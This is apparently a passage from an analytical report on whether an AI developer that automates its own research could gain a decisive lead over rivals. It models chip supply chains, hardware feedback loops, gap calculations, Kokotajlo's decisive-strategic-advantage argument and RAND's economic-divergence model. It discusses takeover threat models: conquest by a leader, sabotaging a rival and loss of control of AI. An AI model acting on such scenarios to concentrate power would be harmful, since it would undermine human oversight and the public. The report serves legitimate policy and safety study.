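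In an October project, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human still set the goals, suggested the main ideas for making the processor faster, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design and checking. They ran 115 simulations and four tests on a board with a reprogrammable chip, so they never had to wait for a factory to make a chip.

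These projects suggest that AI will soon do much of the work before fabrication. They are weaker evidence that it can design a better AI chip than the engineers at Nvidia or Google can, because small processors have far fewer parts that have to work together.

### Everyone waits in the same queue

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's best and those that Google and Amazon design, so every developer in Epoch AI's table of American companies depends on it. To print the finest layers, TSMC needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to the processor.

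A better design doesn't add any capacity to these factories, so its owner has to wait for a slot or take one from another customer. The design may also need more of the scarcest parts, such as HBM. Ordinary memory was a bottleneck in the first TPU, so Google's engineers switched to HBM in the second, which made the memory 30 times as fast. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) shows that the number of HBM stacks per package has since grown from four in TPU v4 to six in v5p and eight in Ironwood, the seventh generation.

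Large orders are also hard to hide. Months before delivery, TSMC, the memory makers and the packaging plants learn how many chips a customer wants, and they supply its rivals too. They have to keep the design confidential, but a rival that suddenly cannot get memory or factory slots will suspect that somebody else has bought them, and will have months to respond.

If the suppliers use AI to improve their own work, the benefits reach all their customers. A better ASML machine at TSMC improves the chips of every company that orders from the factory. This protects American followers much more than Chinese ones. Because of the export controls, a follower in China might learn about a better design but be unable to have it made.

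### How much a better chip would add

Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from these chips has doubled roughly every 12 months. New chips therefore have to join a large stock of old ones. Suppose two developers have equal stocks and each receives enough chips to double the number in a year. The leader's new chips are *q* times as good as the follower's. After *t* years of deliveries, the compute ratio is:

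(1 + q·t) / (1 + t)

The table also gives the extra time lead, using the previous section's formula and a software doubling time of four and a half months.

| Months of deliveries | Compute ratio if q = 2 | Extra lead | Compute ratio if q = 10 | Extra lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 months | 2.8 | 6.7 months |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.9 months | 4.0 | 9.0 months |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.6 months | 5.5 | 11.1 months |

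A twofold advantage is already large, since it would put the leader about a full chip generation ahead. Google's TPUv7, from 2025, counts as 2.3 of Nvidia's H100s, from 2022. A tenfold advantage would be enough for an escape, but it would use up one of the two tenfold improvements that Davidson and colleagues think chips can still make with the present kind of technology.

Better chips could help the leader more than the table shows. The leader could concentrate the new chips on its largest training runs instead of spreading them over all its work. Where electricity is the limit, it could also double a site's compute without waiting for a new power supply, by replacing old chips with new ones that do twice as much per watt.

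### Ways to get ahead in the queue

Google is the main exception to the rule that developers buy their hardware from others. The eighth generation of its TPUs has separate versions for training (TPU 8t) and for running models (TPU 8i), according to TechInsights' *Google Cloud Next ’26* (2026). If Google DeepMind took the lead, its AI could improve the chips it would later run on, and Google would not have to show the design to a competitor. Google would still need TSMC and the memory makers. So far, it has also rented TPUs to Anthropic, which uses its hardware advantage to earn income rather than build a lead. It could stop when the contracts run out.

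Companies can also pay for factory output in advance. Suppose the two developers in the example get equally good chips, but the leader has reserved two-thirds of the deliveries. After a year it has 1.4 times the follower's compute, almost the same ratio as if it had the better chip and an equal share of deliveries. With both advantages it has 2.2 times the follower's compute, which adds about five months to its lead. Reserved capacity is available sooner than a new design, because the leader can use it to make existing chips. But it has to reserve the capacity before it knows whether it will need the chips.

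A supplier might also promise one buyer its whole output of a new chip or memory type. Suppliers normally avoid this because it would make them dependent on that buyer, but a leader with far better AI could offer something no other customer has, such as help with the supplier's own research. The leader would probably need several such deals at once, because the companies involved are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Any of these companies or their governments could refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the supply chain's owners to have considerable indirect power over an explosion that needs better chips.

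### Three feedback loops

Better chips can run more AI researchers, which can design still better chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this chip-technology loop from the software loop and from a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
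| Software | Research at AI developers | Months, to train a model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, then about a year to replace the stock of chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining and transport | Years, to build a factory | 80% | 5 on Earth, 9 more with all the sun's energy |

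They expect AI to take over chip research after software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their juniors and never reaches an AI company's training data, and the experiments need physical equipment. Delays also vary a lot within the loop. An existing factory can use a new chip layout, while an improvement to ASML's machines helps only after somebody builds and installs the new machines.

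The two slower loops, chip technology and chip production, are more likely than software to produce acceleration. For chip technology, the main evidence is that each doubling of all research inputs has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower figure when only the number of researchers grows, but still above 1. For chip production, they argue that doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, unless raw materials run short. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% with software and chip technology together, and at 90% with all three loops. These are rough judgements. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which sets out the reasoning, gives only qualitative arguments and leaves out anything people might do to slow AI down.

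The chip-production loop might also change who leads. China and the Gulf states can expand their industry quickly, so an explosion that needed thousands of new factories and power stations could favour them over a developer whose advantage was in software.

### Weak loops that explode together

The feedback loops can together make growth explosive even if none is strong enough to do so alone. The 2026 NBER working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describes two ways they reinforce one another. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

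A simple version follows from the research equation. By Ord's formula, AI labour grows when either chips or software improve. Let r_s be the value of r for software, and r_h the same ratio for the quality of chips. If AI does all the research in both fields, one doubling of effort leads to r_s + r_h doublings of AI labour, and progress accelerates if:

r_s + r_h > 1

Suppose r_s is 0.7 and r_h is 0.5. With software alone, one doubling of effort brings 0.7 doublings of AI labour, those bring 0.49, and the loop dies out. With chips alone, it dies out faster. Together they bring 1.2 doublings, then 1.44, then 1.73. If r_s were 0.8, the lowest value considered earlier, an r_h of only 0.2 would keep the loop going. Better chips also provide more compute for experiments, which a software loop on fixed hardware lacks, so they would help most if research is compute-bound.

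The simple version assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. But while the 0.7 would come back as extra AI labour within months, the 0.5 would come back only after factories had replaced much of the existing stock of chips. Progress would slow down, pick up when new chips arrived and slow down again. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years, assuming only 5% automation outside software research. They also find that tasks AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Six years is a very short time for an economy, but it is 18 times as long as a four-month lead.

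Money makes the combined loop stronger but not much quicker. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar economic loop, in which AI raises output and the output pays for more compute. They warn that a lack of power, a lack of capital or slow growth in the wider economy may limit how much compute anyone can add.

### What a lead of a few months is worth in hardware

Suppose that in month 0 the leader's AI becomes able to design a chip twice as good. It finishes the design in one month, and the first chips are running in month 7. A follower four months behind reaches the same ability in month 4 and has its own chips running in month 11. The leader has the better chip to itself from month 7 to month 11. By then its compute ratio has risen to 1.25, which is worth about six weeks of extra lead. After that, both developers receive the better chip, and the ratio falls to about 1.13 by month 19.

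In the first six months or so, a new chip design has no effect, so a leader can get more compute only from chips that already exist or are on order. Over the first year, a leader could plausibly gain a factor of up to 1.3 from better chips if it started with an almost finished design and the follower had none. Larger factors take two years or more, and gains from new factories take longer still.

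Earlier software progress also affects the hardware race. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and the hardware loops then begin slowly. A follower a few months behind would catch up during the slowdown and start the hardware race about level with the leader. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI can sharply cut delays in chipmaking. The leader would already have escaped its rivals through software, and faster chipmaking would help it stay ahead after its software reached its limits.

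## Calculate whether the gap widens or closes

New chips take half a year or more to arrive, so a race that lasts about a year runs mostly on existing hardware. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), an overview of positions on superintelligent AI, describes a "dominance doctrine" about such a race. On this view, once AI does AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, faster and faster. The estimates collected so far are enough to calculate when this would be true of two developers.

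### Two developers on the same path

Suppose the leader's AI takes over all its research in month 0, and the follower reaches the same point in month 4. This four-month gap matches the central estimate of today's lead. Both have the same fixed amount of compute, and neither learns anything from the other.

If a developer's chips are fixed, its pace of progress depends only on how good its software already is. In month 4 the follower is therefore where the leader was four months earlier, and it then repeats the leader's progress. The time lead stays at four months whatever the values of λ and β, and only the capability gap changes.

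Take the software-bound case first, with the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues used, 1.40 and 1.01. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^0.39, and the equation has the solution:

A = (1 − t/T)^(−1/0.39)

Here t is the time in months and T is the month in which the formula gives infinitely good software. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, 1 − 4.5/T must equal 2^(−0.39), or 0.763, so T is 19:

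A = (1 − t/19)^(−2.56)

The follower's level is the same formula with t − 4 in place of t. Dividing one by the other gives the gap:

gap = [(23 − t)/(19 − t)]^2.56

If research is fully compute-bound, effort stays constant. With β close to 1, software improves by about the same absolute amount every month. It reaches twice its starting level after 4.5 months, three times after nine, and four times after 13.5. In month 12, the leader is at 3.7 times the starting level and the follower is at 2.8, so the leader's level is 1.3 times the follower's.

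| Month | Software-bound, λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Software-bound, λ = 1, β = 0.72 | r = 1 | Compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The follower is four months behind in every cell of the table. The dominance doctrine is right only about the first two columns. It assumes that the abilities of the best AI systems alone would determine the pace of research, which means that research is software-bound with r above 1.

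The second column has the same r as the first but the more believable λ of 1, and its gap in month 16 is less than half as large.

Real research probably lies between the software-bound and compute-bound cases. Suppose effort grows with software, as in the first column, until a shortage of compute stops it at five times its starting level (the cautious cap from the discussion of σ). The gap rises to about 2.4 in month 10 and falls to 1.6 by month 16. With a cap of 32 times the starting level, it peaks at about 5 in month 15. In both cases the gap is widest just after the leader's effort reaches the cap, while the follower's effort is still growing towards it.

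### Changing one input at a time

The following variations all start from the first column, where the gap widens fastest.

**Ideas leak**, but between two developers this close, leaks matter only if they are faster than the follower's own research. If the follower can use each of the leader's ideas two months after the leader first has it working, the follower is never more than two months behind, and the gap in month 12 falls from 3.2 to 1.9. With a diffusion delay of three months, the central estimate for automated research, the gap falls to 2.5. A delay of six months, the central estimate for 2026, makes no difference, because the follower finds every idea itself within four months.

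**Software reaches a ceiling.** If software can get no better than 100 times its starting level, the leader reaches that ceiling just before month 16. The follower is then at about 12 times the starting level, so the gap is about 8. It closes over the next four months. The lowest ceiling that Forethought considers is a millionfold improvement, for which the formula gives a gap of almost 20,000 shortly before month 19. But software would by then be doubling more than once a day, which no developer could manage if each improvement required a training run.

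**The follower has more compute.** Let *m* be the follower's pace divided by the leader's when both have equally good software, and L the time lead at the start. The follower overtakes the leader in this month:

m · L / (m − 1)

If the follower has twice the leader's compute, *m* is 2^1.40, or about 2.6, and the follower overtakes at about month 6. If λ is 1, *m* is 2 and it overtakes in month 8. The formula holds for any r, because both developers pass through the same levels and only their speeds differ. Overtaking takes much longer when the advantage in compute is small. With λ at 1, a follower with 1.4 times the leader's compute overtakes in month 14, and one with 1.1 times as much overtakes in month 44, long after the race would be over.

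**The leader has more compute.** OpenAI probably has about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic. With this advantage, and with λ equal to 1 for the effect of compute, the follower needs 1.4 months to make the progress the leader makes in one. The time lead therefore grows from four months to almost nine by month 12, when the gap is about 5.

| Change to the first column | Gap in month 12 | Gap in month 16 | Afterwards |
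|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 8.8 | Widens |
| Ideas leak after two months | 1.9 | 3.7 | Widens |
| Ceiling at 100 times the starting level | 3.2 | 7.7 | Closes by month 20 |
| Leader has 1.4 times the compute | 5.2 | 24 | Widens |

The leader's extra compute has a larger effect here than the leak does. If the leader also had more chips on order, the gap would depend on who received new hardware first, and the calculation would have to include their suppliers.

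### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is the generation time, the wait before an improvement reaches the AI researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this wait and allows for part of each gain being lost during development.

The gap still widens, but much more slowly, if improvements take time to reach the AI researchers. Suppose each improvement takes three months, roughly the length of a long training run, and software had been doubling every 4.5 months before month 0. Everything else is as in the first column, including the first doubling of 4.5 months. Solving the equation step by step then gives a gap of 2.4 in month 12 and about 3 in month 16, compared with 3.2 and 8.8 without the delay. The large numbers in the first column therefore depend on AI researchers that can improve themselves without waiting for a new model.

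The calculation also oversimplifies how each developer's explosion starts. AI takes over research gradually, so the leader would already be working faster than the follower before either had automated everything. The follower could therefore be more than four months behind when its own explosion began, or less than that if the last few tasks proved hard to automate and delayed the leader.

Two real developers also look for ideas in different places, and a lucky find such as a better architecture could be worth more than four months of ordinary progress.

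Finally, the equation leaves out decisions by companies and governments. A leader might stop selling its best model, move chips from customers to research, sabotage its rival, or slow down. If it stopped all research for four months to deal with a safety problem while the follower carried on, the follower would catch up. A government could also impose a pause on one company or both, and pausing both would leave the time lead unchanged.

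### Whether a short lead can be enough

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known case that a small lead could be decisive. In 2019 he considered a "soft takeoff", in which AI develops like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects taking part. He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. The best warships of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage. Leads of that length are common in technology, and the present lead in AI is slightly more than 0.3 years.

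The lead would have to last. Kokotajlo thought it could, because a company can keep its ideas secret more easily than a whole economy can, and because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research. The leading project would have the most ideas and would also find new ones fastest.

He later withdrew this part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The two-developer calculation gives the same result.

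If most ideas are public, the leader's time lead shrinks when the whole field speeds up. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that a follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, nearly all from published work. The leader is a year ahead. If the whole field then works ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the 100 secret ideas give the leader only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas, and it can't collect them that fast if it makes only a tenth of the discoveries itself. Kokotajlo compares the public ideas to a strong wind that pushes both the leader's car and the follower's.

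He concluded that a takeoff spread over many projects has a strong built-in tendency to prevent any of them from gaining a decisive advantage. But he thought one company might gain one if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start.

His correction is sound, but it matters less in 2026 than it would have in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their best methods, so the wind is weaker, and both companies resemble the two cars more than they resemble projects that depend on public research. The correction also applies only to the time lead. When a commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over would depend on the lead in ideas, he answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". If a takeover depends on how much better the leader's AI systems are at a given moment, the relevant measure is the distance between the cars, which does grow while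 both accelerate. What remains of his original argument is the claim that a fixed number of months becomes more valuable as progress gets faster.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

A leader could also stay ahead through its income rather than its research. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs of countries. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead feeds on itself, so that the other can no longer catch up in any relevant time. The model follows the leader's advantage in technology, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware, all measured as logarithms of ratios. Without hardware limits, and once the initial head start has faded, the first two change as follows:

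change in technology gap = a · (technology gap) + b · (deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = c · (technology gap) + d · (deployment gap)

The gap tends to close if *a* is negative, because rivals copy the leader's technology, and to widen if *a* is positive, because better technology helps produce still better technology. The terms *b* and *c* describe a "development flywheel", in which using AI widely improves it and better AI gets used more widely. This can make the blocs diverge even when *a* and *d* are both negative, provided *b* · *c* is larger than *a* · *d*. For example, if each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, values of *b* and *c* just above 0.2 are enough.

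In a third loop, higher income pays for hardware, the hardware allows wider use, and wider use raises income and improves the technology. A chip shortage then protects the richer bloc, because it can afford more chips.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 years with randomly chosen values:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (a) | −0.30 to 0.50 a year |
| Deployment gap's effect on itself (d) | −0.36 to −0.09 |
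| Learning from deployment (b) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of technology on deployment (c) | 0 to 1 |
| Effect of the income gap on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Length of the initial head start | 3, 6, 12 or 24 months |

The gap eventually closed in 20 to 24% of the runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income grew to 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gap closed. In Sytsma's model, as in the two-developer calculation, the feedback determines whether the gap widens or closes, and the size of the lead affects how much it changes.

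These percentages are weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is, because they depend on the range chosen for *a*, and whether *a* is positive is in dispute. All values between −0.30 and 0.50 were equally likely, so *a* was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, which therefore began with a technology gap that fed on itself. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached the hundredfold income gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%).

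The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on several guesses. Sytsma started from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months. He then assumed that automation makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. He also assumed that only the leader automates its research, but a follower four months behind would soon do so too.

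The two-developer calculation gives values of *a* much further from zero than Sytsma's, both positive and negative. Attributing all of the change in the first table's gaps between months 4 and 16 to *a* gives about +1.3 a year in the first column, +0.7 in the second, 0 in the third and −1.1 in the last. Those rates could not last for 20 years, as Sytsma's do, and they describe AI software rather than a whole economy's technology. But they suggest that his range is too narrow for the first year or two of automated research, and that the outcome in that period depends even more on whether compute is the bottleneck.

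The 82 runs that reached a hundredfold gap with a negative *a* are the most relevant to a compute-bound world. In 80 of them, the main cause was the slow loop through income and hardware. Sytsma's shorter article of the same name, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 14.5 years for these cases, compared with about ten when *a* is positive, with the fastest taking around three. So even if scarce compute kept two developers close at first, the richer one could buy its way ahead over a decade or more, unless its rivals found as much money.

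The slower loop is also easier for a rival to stop. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and equipment. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases with a negative *a*, but in only 12% of cases with a positive *a*. Acting earlier raised the 12% figure to about 25%.

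Sytsma's model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that there are no third parties or alliances, and that the effects stay the same however large the gap becomes. These assumptions favour a runaway leader. In reality, catching up may get easier as a follower falls further behind, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that adding this would turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model also assumes that the leader can use its AI reliably and never loses control of it, so the model can't be used to judge whether a balance of power would restrain the AI systems themselves.

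### Signs to watch for

The capability gap is a poor early warning, because most of the time available to respond has passed before the gap becomes obvious. In month 4 of the two-developer calculation, the gap is between 1.8 and 1.9 in every column, and even in month 8 the two software-bound columns differ from the r = 1 column by at most 0.3. The pace of software progress shows the difference much sooner. By month 4, it is 18 to 27% higher than at the start if research is software-bound, and 47% lower if research is compute-bound.

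In practice developers keep adding chips, which would hide the slowdown in the compute-bound case. So the sign of a software-bound race is progress that speeds up by more than the extra compute can explain.

| Case | What outsiders or auditors would see |
|---|---|
| Software-bound, gap widening | Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, on about the same compute. The follower stays a few months behind but falls further behind in points |
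| Compute-bound, gap closing | Progress picks up when new clusters open and not when better AI researchers arrive. Companies move chips from running AI researchers to experiments |
| Ideas leaking | Followers' models gain new abilities within weeks, including on private tests that their developers could not train for |
| Ceiling near | Efficiency gains shrink at the leader first, while the follower's continue |
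| Follower with more compute | The follower's time lag shrinks from one model to the next, although it publishes no notable new methods |
| Income loop | The leader's share of the world's AI chips rises year after year, along with its share of revenue |

The Epoch Capabilities Index can partly show whether the gap is widening or closing. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. If the top score began to rise by 28 points a year, the same lag would equal more than 9. Reporting that the follower was "still four months behind" would then be true but misleading, because the gap in points would have grown. The index can't separate software from compute, though, so it would not show on its own which had caused the acceleration.

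Only the developers have the data needed to calculate whether the gap will widen or close. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report such data to the authorities and to independent auditors. It would include the pace of efficiency improvements, the share of research contributions that AI produces, and how each company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The spending breakdown is especially useful for this calculation. If a company kept adding AI researchers on a fixed budget for experiments and its efficiency gains did not speed up, compute would be the likely bottleneck.

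So far, the public evidence does not suggest that the leader is pulling further ahead. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analysed data from LM Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. They found that developers improve most in the categories where they trail competitors, that a growing number of models cluster near the top, and that customers spread their use over more developers than before. In their theory, diminishing returns can produce this clustering, since a developer that is behind gains more from the same investment. These findings are consistent with a closing gap, but people's preferences between answers are a weak measure of a model's research ability, and neither source covers unreleased models.
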